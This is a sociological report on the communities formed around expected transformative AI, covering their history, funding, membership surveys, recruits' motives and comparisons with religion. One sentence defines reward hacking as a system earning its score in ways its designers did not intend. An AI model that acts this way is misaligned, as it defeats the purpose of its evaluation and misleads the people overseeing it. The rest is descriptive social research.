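# The social dynamics of communities built around expected transformative AI

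## Which communities have formed around expected transformative AI?

Several communities have formed around the expectation that artificial intelligence will transform the world, perhaps within their members' lifetimes. They include researchers who try to make advanced AI safe, staff of the companies that build it, enthusiasts who want it sooner, and campaigners who want to stop it. These groups quarrel a good deal, but many of them trace back to a small circle of futurists in the 1990s, and they often share friends, employers and donors. Most have no membership list, so it is often unclear who belongs, and any estimate of their size is rough.

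### The basic terms

The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Holden Karnofsky, 2016) explained why Karnofsky's grant-making organisation, Open Philanthropy, meant to spend heavily on the subject. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition gave three ways AI could qualify. It might do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. It might do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, at about the cost of hiring people. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition itself. None of these requires a human-like mind. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty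 years at 10% or more, a view that Open Philanthropy itself described as very contentious.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower and less settled idea. Roughly, it means AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities and scores OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects definitions of this kind and rejects them, partly on the grounds that human cognition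 is not very general. Because definitions differ, two people who both predict AGI by 2030 can be predicting different events.

Superintelligence goes further, to AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its usual meaning and also defined existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how severely. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity could therefore survive an existential catastrophe in a permanently stunted state. A conventional world war falls outside the category because people could recover from it. Anyone who accepts this ranking will tend to put a small chance of extinction ahead of large but recoverable harms, which explains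 much of what some of these communities do. At the time, Bostrom roughly ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction by likelihood and placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind nanotechnology misuse, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

### Extropians, singularitarians and rationalists

The earliest of these groups did not put AI first either. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Their best-known branch in the 1990s, the extropians, began with a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow launched in 1988, and an Extropy Institute followed in 1992. Extropians looked forward to longer lives, superintelligence, molecular machines and minds copied into computers, and most wanted little government interference. A reporter for The Observer (1995) met some of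 them at an apartment in Culver City, California, and described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians.

The extropians' mailing list probably mattered more than their conferences, according to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), a participant's account. It names the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Hal Finney among the list's regulars. *A Double Feature on the Extropians* adds Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and Max More has confirmed both names in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress. Not everyone liked the extropians' politics. In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to cover the whole political spectrum and win academic respect, and by the mid-2000s it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. James Hughes's *The Politics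 of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) contrasts its liberal-democratic outlook with the extropians' libertarian one. Many extropians later continued their projects under other names.

A second group focused on a single event, the "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He asked whether people could avoid this and, if not, whether they could steer events to survive it. Believers in the singularity felt both hope and fear, in varying proportions.

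The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has moved from one end of that range to the other, while continuing to expect superintelligence. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI now says that its original purpose was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It later turned to the alignment problem (how to make such a system pursue what people want), and it took its current name in 2013. Its staff now hold that the default outcome is human extinction and that all AI development should stop until someone solves alignment.

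Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the rationalist community to 2006–2009, when readers gathered around the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where Yudkowsky wrote at length about how to reason well. In the same years, the Singularity Institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, ran an annual summit and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a major donor. Rationalists want people to hold beliefs in proportion to the evidence and update them by the rules of probability. Many also took from Yudkowsky the view that AI could be catastrophic. Some treat rationalism as a set of mental habits, and others as a social world of meetups, shared friends and small organisations.

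### Effective altruism and the AI safety field

Effective altruism (EA) began with the question of how a person can help others most with a given amount of money or time. It took shape at Oxford University around 2010. Its early causes included global poverty, which many members still work on, but a large part of the movement came to think that protecting the long-term future mattered more. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, describes this shift towards threats to humanity's survival and says that many people came to AI safety through EA. The movement still brings people to the field. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in EA, places AI in a series of technologies that includes the plough and the steam engine.

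EA brought far more money than the earlier groups had ever had. According to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022 and less than $1 million from its next listed funder. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried promised far more that year through his FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed along with his exchange.

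The AI safety field drew on all of these circles and on academic science. The chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started in 2012. It also includes the Future of Life Institute, which dates from 2014 and soon received $10 million from Elon Musk for research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, with turning the philosophers' worry about extinction into a technical agenda. The 2016 paper's five problems include reward hacking, in which a system earns its score in a way its designers did not intend, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems on tasks that people cannot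 easily check.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, argue that these overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and methods for producing knowledge. They point to its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The argument is persuasive for the core of the field but less so at the edges, where someone may study how to make a model robust without having read Bostrom.

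In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time for AI safety organisations, about 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other work. A comparable estimate for 2022 was 400, of whom 100 were non-technical. Some of the rise must come from better counting, since the newer data show non-technical staff growing roughly linearly since 2010, which is hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase in three years. The 2025 figure misses many university researchers and Chinese groups. It also includes some people who might object to being described as working on AI safety, such as the staff of the AI Now Institute, which criticises the industry mostly over present harms.

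Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of people in the field for 2026, but many are entering it. Research fellowships, the usual way in, may train 2,000 to 2,500 people this year, about twice the size of the whole field in 2025, though many of them will not find jobs in it. Funding decisions are much more concentrated, with perhaps 30 to 60 grant-makers worldwide allocating hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Probably well over half of the philanthropic total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

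### The laboratories, the accelerationists and the campaigns to stop

Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their leaders expect AGI and want to build it, and they generally say they want to do so safely. A job at a laboratory is weak evidence that someone shares these beliefs, and the workforce has grown quickly, at OpenAI from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by 2025. The overlap with EA is clearer among senior figures. When Karnofsky wrote his 2016 forecast, the technical advisers he relied on most were three close friends he had met through EA and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped to found Anthropic. Karnofsky warned at the time that the three were not a representative sample of researchers.

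Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and regard most efforts to slow it as the real danger. The best-known version, effective accelerationism, is named as a jibe at effective altruism. It is a loose online following rather than an organisation, with supporters among technology founders and investors, and its optimism and dislike of regulation recall the extropians. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of both camps, as saying that accelerationists and effective altruists hold visions of the future that are "more or less identical". The comparison has some force, since both picture a civilisation remade by advanced technology, but it leaves out their dispute over how fast to develop AI and who may interfere.

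People who campaign to pause or stop AI accept much of the safety field's forecast but think research alone will not be enough. MIRI is now part of this group, as are PauseAI and ControlAI, which were both founded in 2023 and had around 20 and 10 full-time staff respectively in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which had earlier spent Musk's gift on safety research, organised an open letter in 2023 that asked laboratories to suspend their largest training runs for six months. A year later, Frazier judged that the letter had drawn headlines but done nothing to slow the technology.

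### A rival that rejects the framing

The AI ethics community did not form around expected transformative AI, and many of its members think the expectation is harmful. Its researchers and advocates concentrate on what AI systems do to people now: biased decisions, surveillance, loss of privacy, and the treatment of the poorly paid workers who label data. Time describes the treatment of these workers and the ideology behind AGI as the two main lines of work at DAIR, the research institute of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies, among them transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism and effective altruism. They trace the drive for AGI back through these to Anglo-American eugenics, and urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks that engineers can test for safety. Their account is largely accurate about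 who knew whom, but social ties such as a shared mailing list cannot establish that members also inherited the attitudes of eugenicists. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defends these groups as people trying, in a fairly ordinary way, to improve the world.

Even the meaning of "safety" is disputed. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a 2022 White House blueprint, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with a 2024 California bill aimed at mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) would count all work to reduce harm from AI as safety research, including work on bias and privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that people in the field often do not talk or act that way.

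### Three questions to keep apart

Transformative AI was hypothetical for most of this history, but it is much less so now. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution would go beyond all of this and is still a forecast, but people can no longer dismiss it because the technology is distant.

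Arguments about these communities tend to conflate three questions. The first is why people believe in transformative AI, which depends on their lives, including what they read, whom they met and who pays them. The second is how the belief affects friendship, status, money and authority within a group. The third is whether the belief is true, which depends on the technology and the economy. Answers to the first two questions cannot settle the third. A student who picks up the idea from friends may be right, and an executive may profit from a forecast that is also sound. A careful reasoner with nothing to gain may still get the date wrong by decades.

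## Who joins, and what draws them?

The best data on recruits come from surveys that effective altruists and rationalists fill in almost every year. The 2,078 people who answered the 2024 EA Survey were 32 years old on average. About 69% were men and 26% women, three quarters were white, and 70% placed themselves on the political left. About 30% of those with a university education had attended one of the 25 highest-ranked universities. Half had got involved by the age of 24.

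The rationalists are more male and more technical. Among the 558 respondents to the 2023 LessWrong census, the average age was 30.5, about three quarters were men and 15% women, and more than half worked or studied in computing. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, overlap with this group but are older. In an early 2025 survey, their average age was nearly 38, and 88% were male.

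The average age in both communities has risen, but by less than one year per year. In the EA Survey, it rose by five years between 2014 and 2024. *2022 Survey Results* reports that the average on LessWrong stayed at 27 from 2009 to 2014 and had reached only 30 by 2022, and compares the pattern to a college campus. An average can stay this flat only if young people keep arriving while older ones leave, or at least stop answering surveys.

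### How people arrive

In 2024, survey respondents had most often heard of effective altruism through someone they knew (17.9%), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (15.8%) and a book, article or blog post (12.7%). LessWrong, a website about how to reason, had introduced 39.1% of respondents in 2014, but its share has since fallen to single digits. The share introduced by 80,000 Hours rose from 3–5% in 2014 and 2015 to nearly a quarter of the newest recruits.

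Some of this shift may reflect who promoted the survey. 80,000 Hours advertised the 2024 survey to its audience, and without respondents who came through its link, its share drops to 11.5%. The earliest surveys may have drawn heavily on LessWrong readers in the same way. The direction of the shift is probably right, but its exact size is doubtful.

Survey respondents also reported what had helped them get involved in effective altruism. Among highly engaged members, 60.9% named personal contact with other effective altruists as important, compared with 26.5% of less engaged members.

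Rationalists more often join through reading. In the 2023 census, 28.5% of respondents had found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry who investigates magic. Another 16% followed a link from Alexander's blog, and only 11% came through a friend.

At least six motives could explain these patterns. People may find the arguments convincing, feel that the moral stakes oblige them to act, want their lives to mean something, like the company, enjoy the status and the hard problems, or want a job. Most members probably have several of these motives at once, so the useful question is how much each one explains, and at what stage.

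### Argument and moral stakes

Many members say that arguments drew them in, and a good deal of evidence supports them. In the 2023 census, 38% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's very long series of essays on reasoning, and few people would read that much just for the company.

The cleanest test of argument comes from people who had not joined anything. Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022), in *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*, surveyed students at New York University and gave them a short introduction to effective altruism. Only 7.4% already knew what it was. Yet 8.8% turned out to be extremely sympathetic, meaning that they agreed with the ideas, wanted to learn more and scored highly on two psychological scales. Of this sympathetic group, just 14.5% had known of the movement beforehand. A few paragraphs cannot have given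 these students new values in a matter of minutes, so the text must have appealed to values they already had. Argument seems to work quickly on a small minority and hardly at all on most other people. (Agreeing with a short text is also cheap, and many of these students would never have changed their careers over it.)

Two scales, which Caviola and colleagues call "expansive altruism" and "effectiveness-focus", help to explain who is in that minority. Each scale has six statements, and people rate their agreement with each one from 1 to 7. Expansive altruism is the willingness to spend one's own time or money on others, including people who are far away and for whom one feels no particular emotion. One statement is about sacrifices for people one will never meet, and another is about the well-being of people who will live thousands of years from now. Effectiveness-focus is the willingness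 to choose whatever does the most good per unit of resource, even when this means passing over someone in need.

American adults average 4.4 on each scale, and the two are only weakly correlated, at 0.23 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Many people are generous without being calculating, or the reverse. The table shows how each scale correlates with other answers from a sample of 259 American adults.

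| | Expansive altruism | Effectiveness-focus |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with effective altruism | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Openness to changing career | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Empathic concern for others | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Acceptance of harming a few to help many | 0.02 | 0.34 |

People who score higher on effectiveness-focus tend to agree with effective altruism, while those who score higher on expansive altruism tend to want to act on it. Only 14% of a larger American sample averaged 5 or more on both scales, compared with 81% of 226 effective altruists. The book *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* begins with the puzzle of why an idea that seems obvious has remained niche. Part of the answer may be that it requires two dispositions that seldom occur together. The correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because the psychologists who built the scales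 dropped statements that failed to predict interest in effective altruism.

There is only weak evidence that the shortage of women has the same explanation. Of the 75 Americans who averaged 5 or more on both scales, 27% were women, almost exactly their share of the EA Survey. That match may well be a coincidence, since the figure was 40% among the 15 people who averaged 6 or more, and gender had no significant correlation with agreement at New York University. Women in the movement are more likely than men to say that personal contact helped them get involved (52% against 43%) and much less likely to credit LessWrong or Astral Codex Ten. Recruiting through mostly male blogs will bring in fewer women even if just as many women as men would agree with the movement.

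The argument is largely about moral stakes, so the two are hard to separate. Comparing effective altruists with other unusually generous people is one way to isolate the moral part. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) recruited 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, and 176 ordinary adults of similar background. Both groups of altruists had a wider circle of moral concern than the ordinary adults and agreed more strongly that one should help impartially. Effective altruists were more accepting than the donors of harm to a few for the benefit of many, and they cared less about reciprocity and deference to authority. Law et al. (2026) add that effective altruists tend to stand out for reasoning ability and organ donors for empathy.

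The donors make a useful control because they clearly care about strangers but have not organised themselves around AI, so concern for strangers is evidently not enough to make people do so. Effective altruists differ in being ready to calculate and somewhat indifferent to what authorities think. Within the movement, similar traits are associated with prioritising AI risk. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises answers from about 1,850 people in the 2024 EA Survey. Those who gave AI risk a high priority were more likely to endorse longtermism (the view that protecting the long-term future is a leading moral priority) and to favour long shots with a very large payoff, and less likely to defer to mainstream experts.

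Even so, many people who encounter the arguments are not persuaded. Readers of Astral Codex Ten have had years of exposure to the case for existential risk from AI, but in early 2025 only 17% of them were extremely worried about it. Another 26% were somewhat worried, and 35% were worried little or not at all. Among AI researchers, *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that academics with less experience are more sympathetic to these concerns. Perhaps they have fewer preconceptions about the arguments or less invested in the field as it stands. The report draws on informal surveys and cautions that they are only a rough guide.

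### A search for meaning, or a taste for science fiction

Critics of these communities often suspect that people whose lives feel insignificant are drawn to a story in which their own generation decides the fate of humanity. Few studies have tested this idea on members. The nearest evidence is about the general public's views on mind uploading, the old extropian hope of copying a person's mind into a computer.

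In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) asked 1,007 adults to read a short story partly based on Yudkowsky's writing. In the story, a researcher injects himself with tiny robots that replace his brain cells one by one, until his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Readers then rated the morality of his action from 1 to 7. Those who felt more strongly that their own existence mattered tended to approve less (correlation −0.19). Having a sense of purpose and feeling that life made sense were even more weakly linked to disapproval, and these links disappeared once the researchers controlled for mattering. Approval averaged 4.58 among people who expected no afterlife, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among those who expected one.

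The correlation is in the direction that the search for meaning predicts, but at −0.19 it is small, accounting for less than 4% of the variation in people's answers. The analysis was also exploratory, which makes a chance result more likely, and approving of a fictional scientist is very different from moving to Berkeley to work on alignment. The large majority of atheists on LessWrong does not settle whether the expectation of AI also meets a religious need.

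The evidence for science fiction is stronger. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou et al., 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in total, in which familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval of mind uploading. People who were anxious about death also approved more, while those who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who valued bodily and spiritual purity, approved less. Because the topic is popular around LessWrong, the team also measured how inclined participants were towards rational thinking, but this did not account for the results. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo et al., 2021) found that Machiavellianism, a tendency to be manipulative and self-interested, also predicted approval.

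The same taste appears in research on improving the brain with drugs, implants or training. In *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?*, younger people and science fiction fans were more willing to accept such enhancement. *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* reports that interests, including science fiction, predicted acceptance better than anything else in the study, although the effects were again small. *Personality and willingness towards performance enhancement and body modification* cites an Austrian survey in which people more open to new experience viewed mind uploading less negatively.

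These findings fit the communities' history fairly well. Vernor Vinge, who popularised the singularity, was a novelist, and a piece of fan fiction has brought more people to LessWrong than any other route. Fiction may make the idea of a superhuman mind familiar enough that it no longer sounds absurd, or people who already like such ideas may choose such books. The correlations are consistent with either explanation, and fans seldom mention fiction as a motive. Participants in the enhancement study who did mention it mostly gave it as a reason to refuse enhancement, usually because the stories end badly.

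### Friends, status and hard problems

The gap between 60.9% and 26.5% is the main evidence for belonging as a draw, but it has two possible explanations. Friends may bring people deeper into the movement, or people who are already committed may go to conferences, join groups and take jobs there, and so make friends who later seem important. Highly engaged members were also far more likely to credit EA Global, the movement's main conference (24.9% against 3.3%). This fits the second explanation, because few people travel to a conference on a movement they know nothing about.

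This doubt applies less to how people first heard about effective altruism, because that came before any engagement. Of the 201 people who explained which personal contact had told them about it, 35% named a friend and 17% a relative or partner. So people do hear about it through existing relationships, but these account for only a modest share of first encounters. The difference between the engaged and the rest is also much smaller here, with 19.9% for the engaged and 15.6% for the rest.

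Most LessWrong users seem to take part without meeting other members in person. In the 2023 census, 60% of respondents had never been to a meetup, 14% went regularly, and 73% did not meet other members in person as part of everyday life. But a minority find friends, housemates and partners through the community, and about one in six respondents had been in a relationship with someone they met through it. Belonging probably explains why some people become deeply involved better than it explains why people first take an interest.

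Status is harder to measure, and it pulls people in different directions depending on whom they want to impress. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the subcultures of San Francisco's AI industry, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a June 2026 interview that "doomer", a dismissive word for people who fear an AI catastrophe, had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. It suggested a pessimist who would have kept everyone on the farm and prevented the Industrial Revolution. Prestige went to people who built something disruptive and were brazen about it. Sun's examples were Mechanize, a start-up that advertises its wish to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, likewise remarks that online debate had started to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

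Sun thinks this matters mainly because talent is scarce. If caution looks feeble, ambitious young people will choose to make AI more powerful rather than safe. Technical safety research has suffered less, she says, partly because pioneers such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton have made it more respectable by raising the alarm. Her account is plausible, but it is one reporter's impression of one place. In a university philosophy department or at an EA conference, the ranking could easily be reversed.

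Difficult problems plausibly draw people to these communities, but this is hard to prove. Research is the most popular career strategy in the EA Survey, at 18.5%, and it is more common among the highly engaged (22%) than among the rest (14%). AI safety is unusual in offering unsolved problems that some of the cleverest people in the field consider the most important in the world. But these movements are full of programmers and graduates of selective universities, so they would include many people who like puzzles whatever cause they had formed around.

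### Jobs, money and the motives of builders

Money cannot explain how these communities began. The extropians of the 1990s and the early readers of LessWrong had very few paid positions to compete for, and anyone who wanted to get rich would have done better elsewhere. Money may explain much more of the recent growth, since the field now has fellowships, grants and several frontier laboratories that hire. In 2024, 59.2% of EA Survey respondents said that 80,000 Hours, which mainly provides career advice, had been important in getting them involved, up from about 20% in 2014.

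People who seek career advice from a charity often hope for work they can believe in, so they may want meaning as much as a salary. Some members pursue money to give it away, a strategy known as "earning to give". It was the main career plan of 15% of survey respondents in 2024, up from 10% in 2022. The surveys are not much help in understanding the laboratories, where pay is highest, because most employees there need not identify with any movement.

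Sun's interviews with researchers at AI labs fill part of the gap. She spoke with each of them off the record for about an hour and asked for their broad views on AI. When she asked how a normal 17-year-old with average grades should prepare for the future, almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most people she knew in the industry expected mass job losses within a few years, and some thought AI might kill everyone, so a belief that AI is harmless generally does not explain why people keep building it.

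Sun reports several motives, which can overlap in the same person. Many researchers are sincerely optimistic about what AI will do for humanity. Others are determinists, who think the technology will arrive whatever they do. On that view, resigning would achieve nothing. This conclusion is convenient for people with very good jobs, but it may also be correct. Others hope to secure their own position before the formation of a "permanent underclass" of people who have no stake in AI when it takes over the world's work.

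The fear of ending up in an underclass is a financial motive, but only a person who expects transformative AI would have it. A researcher may take a job for the money because they sincerely believe AI will soon change what money is worth, so one cannot simply sort members into believers and careerists.

Sun has met a few prominent figures who do not mind whether humans stay in control, or would rather they did not. One, at a workshop full of people worried about humanity's fate, said that he instead feared a future where "the monkeys are still running the show", meaning humans. Another told her that he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. She does not think such views are common in the laboratories. Her conversations cannot establish how common any of these motives is, because she chose whom to speak to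 and some of the researchers were her friends. They are good evidence that the motives exist, though, since people are likely to be franker off the record than in a company blog post.

### Testing the explanations

All of the membership surveys rely on volunteers. Nobody has a list of effective altruists or rationalists from which to draw a random sample, so there is no way to check how typical the respondents are. Less engaged members are probably under-represented. The LessWrong census had 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023, and such large differences must reflect publicity more than the number of rationalists. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) invites even people who feel merely "rationalist adjacent" to take part, which increases the number of responses but makes it less clear which population they represent. Samples of supposedly similar people can also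 produce different results. A reply to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* used a larger group of active members and found a different ranking of causes.

A worse problem is that people who have left do not answer surveys. Of those who took the EA Survey in 2022, fewer than a quarter can be matched to a response in 2024. Many of the others may have ignored the email, but some will have left for good. The data therefore exclude people who joined for the friendships and then fell out with their friends, as well as people who decided the arguments were wrong. Asking only those who remain will make the arguments look more persuasive, and the company more agreeable, than joiners as a whole found them.

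The surveys also don't separate what attracts people from what membership does to them. Ballan reports that engagement is by far the strongest predictor of what effective altruists prioritise. The highly engaged give higher priority to AI risk, animal welfare and building the movement, while the less engaged put more weight on global poverty and climate change. This pattern could arise because people who worry about AI find more to do in the movement and therefore stay, or because people arrive concerned about poverty, spend years among colleagues who talk about AI, and change their minds.

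Some views do change after people join. Among 228 respondents who described themselves as left-wing in 2022 and answered again in 2024, 27% had moved to the centre-left. It is unclear how much of that shift came from the movement and how much from the world outside it. The psychological studies have the same weakness. Effective altruists may accept harming a few to help many because they have always thought that way, or because they have spent years discussing thought experiments in which it is the right answer. To establish which came first, researchers would need to question people before they join and follow them afterwards, including those who leave. A stronger design would offer places on an introductory course by lottery and compare applicants who won a place with those who didn't.

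The New York University survey comes closest to separating the two because it questioned people before they had joined. Its results suggest that disposition and argument explain initial interest. Weaker evidence suggests that personal ties lead to deeper involvement, and jobs probably explain a good deal of the growth since the early 2020s. The search for meaning has the weakest support of the six explanations, perhaps partly because researchers have tested it only on outsiders reading about mind uploading.

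### Does a social route make a belief suspect?

A belief that came from friends may well be true, as most people's belief that smoking causes cancer is, but the route does affect how much evidence the believer provides. Suppose that a student would pick up the expectation of transformative AI from friends with the same probability whether or not it was correct. In the language of probability that rationalists favour, learning that the student believes it multiplies the odds by

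P(student believes | true) / P(student believes | false) = 1,

which leaves them exactly where they were. The student's opinion is then worthless as evidence, but worthless evidence does not make the claim any less likely.

The same reasoning should make members careful about treating the number of people who agree with them as evidence. If a thousand people took the idea from one series of essays and none of them checked it, their agreement is worth little more than the essayist's opinion, but it is worth much more if many of them independently worked through the argument and looked for errors. Most cases are probably somewhere in between. The point also applies to skeptics. A professor who considers AI risk absurd because everyone in the department does is in the same position as the student.

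### Recruits to protest and recruits to research

Groups that protest against AI draw on a wider public than the research community does. Sun lists trade unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists who oppose data centres, and defenders of the states' right to pass their own AI laws. She thinks they are united more by distrust of concentrated corporate power than by any theory of how AI might escape control. Someone can oppose a data centre because of the electricity bill without expecting transformative AI. PauseAI and ControlAI, by contrast, base their campaigns on much the same forecast as the safety researchers. Comparable surveys of their supporters are hard to find, so there is little basis for assuming that they resemble either the researchers or the people at a data-centre protest.

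Whether someone becomes a protester or a researcher may depend partly on what they are able to do. A computer science graduate with a friend at a laboratory can apply for a research fellowship, or at least argue with the friend. Most people know nobody in the industry and have no say in what it builds. Sun doubts that protesting against data centres or booing graduation speakers is the cleverest way to make AI safer, but thinks many people see no other way to have influence. Two people with the same fears could therefore end up in different groups because of their education and acquaintances. This seems plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it.

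The number of potential recruits differs too. In a 2024 survey of about 1,500 American adults, roughly two thirds were worried that AI would take over many jobs. Fewer than one in ten of the New York University students were strongly sympathetic to effective altruism, which has been one of the main routes into safety research. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, and worrying is much easier than joining a movement. But a movement about jobs and corporate power can appeal to most of the population, while one that asks people to weigh the welfare of strangers thousands of years from now has to recruit from a small and unusual minority.

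## Are these communities religions or cults?

Critics have called belief in superintelligence a religion for decades, and some now call the rationalist community a cult. The two charges need different evidence. Whether a community resembles a religion depends mainly on what its members believe, hope for and do together. A cult is a group that controls and harms its members, whatever it believes. Most religions are not cults, and a group with no religious beliefs can become a cult.

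### The resemblance to religion

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, made the best-known comparison in 2008 and 2010. He saw the pattern of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the writings of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and called it "apocalyptic AI". Susannah Crockford sets out his argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in CDAMM, an academic dictionary of apocalyptic movements. In both traditions, he argued, believers feel out of place in a deeply flawed world and expect a sudden and complete break to end it soon. They expect a perfected existence to follow, in which people have purified bodies or, in the modern version, live on as minds in machines. Both traditions hold that history is already moving toward this outcome, driven by God in the ancient version and by evolution and technology in the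 modern one. Geraci also noted that the ancient writers thought the present world wicked, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil think it ignorant and inadequate.

Kurzweil fits the pattern very well. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs. He expects the singularity to end the fifth by about 2045, and the universe to become intelligent in the sixth.

Crockford uses a broader term, technological millenarianism, for the belief that technology will suddenly perfect human life or destroy it. She compares the optimists with postmillennialists, Christians who think that people must gradually build the golden age themselves, and classes the pessimists as apocalyptic. Besides AI, her category includes cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and the search for biological immortality.

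In *Blessed by the Algorithm* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler examined tweets in which people used that phrase about themselves, as though a recommendation system were a god that hands out favours. She has also written about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user posted in 2010, in which a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Singler compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because disbelief risks an infinite loss. The imagined punishment is very like hell, though it came from reasoning about computers on a largely atheist website. But few rationalists accepted the basilisk argument, and Yudkowsky deleted the post.

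Geraci's pattern fits the extropians and singularitarians better than the AI safety community. Moravec and Kurzweil treat transformative AI as inevitable and mostly welcome. Safety researchers generally treat it as a risk that people can reduce, and many of them don't expect a perfected world unless people first do a lot of difficult work. Some put the chance of catastrophe at around 10% and lobby legislators to prevent it, which apocalyptic preachers have rarely done.

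The comparison to religion is more plausible if religion is defined by shared practice rather than doctrine. Bay Area rationalists have their own holidays, a choir and a conference centre, and many share a strong sense of what matters most. By that standard, though, a political party or football club can also be somewhat religious.

### Groups that treat AI as sacred

A few people do worship AI, or plan to. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded Way of the Future, a church devoted to a godhead based on artificial intelligence. It attracted wide press attention in 2017. He closed it a few years later and has since talked of reviving it. Older movements have given other technologies a sacred role. The Raelians, who believe that extraterrestrials created humans by cloning, regard cloning as the key to immortality and announced in 2002 that they had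 produced a cloned baby.

In Japan, robots sometimes take part in religious life without anyone expecting them to end the world. Geraci attributes this to Shinto and Buddhist ideas that any object may have a spirit or share in Buddha-nature, so a robot can be sacred without first becoming superintelligent.

These attitudes differ greatly from those of the AI safety community, whose members want to correct a superintelligence's goals, keep it under control or not build it at all. People don't normally treat a god in these ways. Some accelerationists come closer to reverence because they welcome machines as humanity's successors, though they seldom pray to them.

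### Does the resemblance matter?

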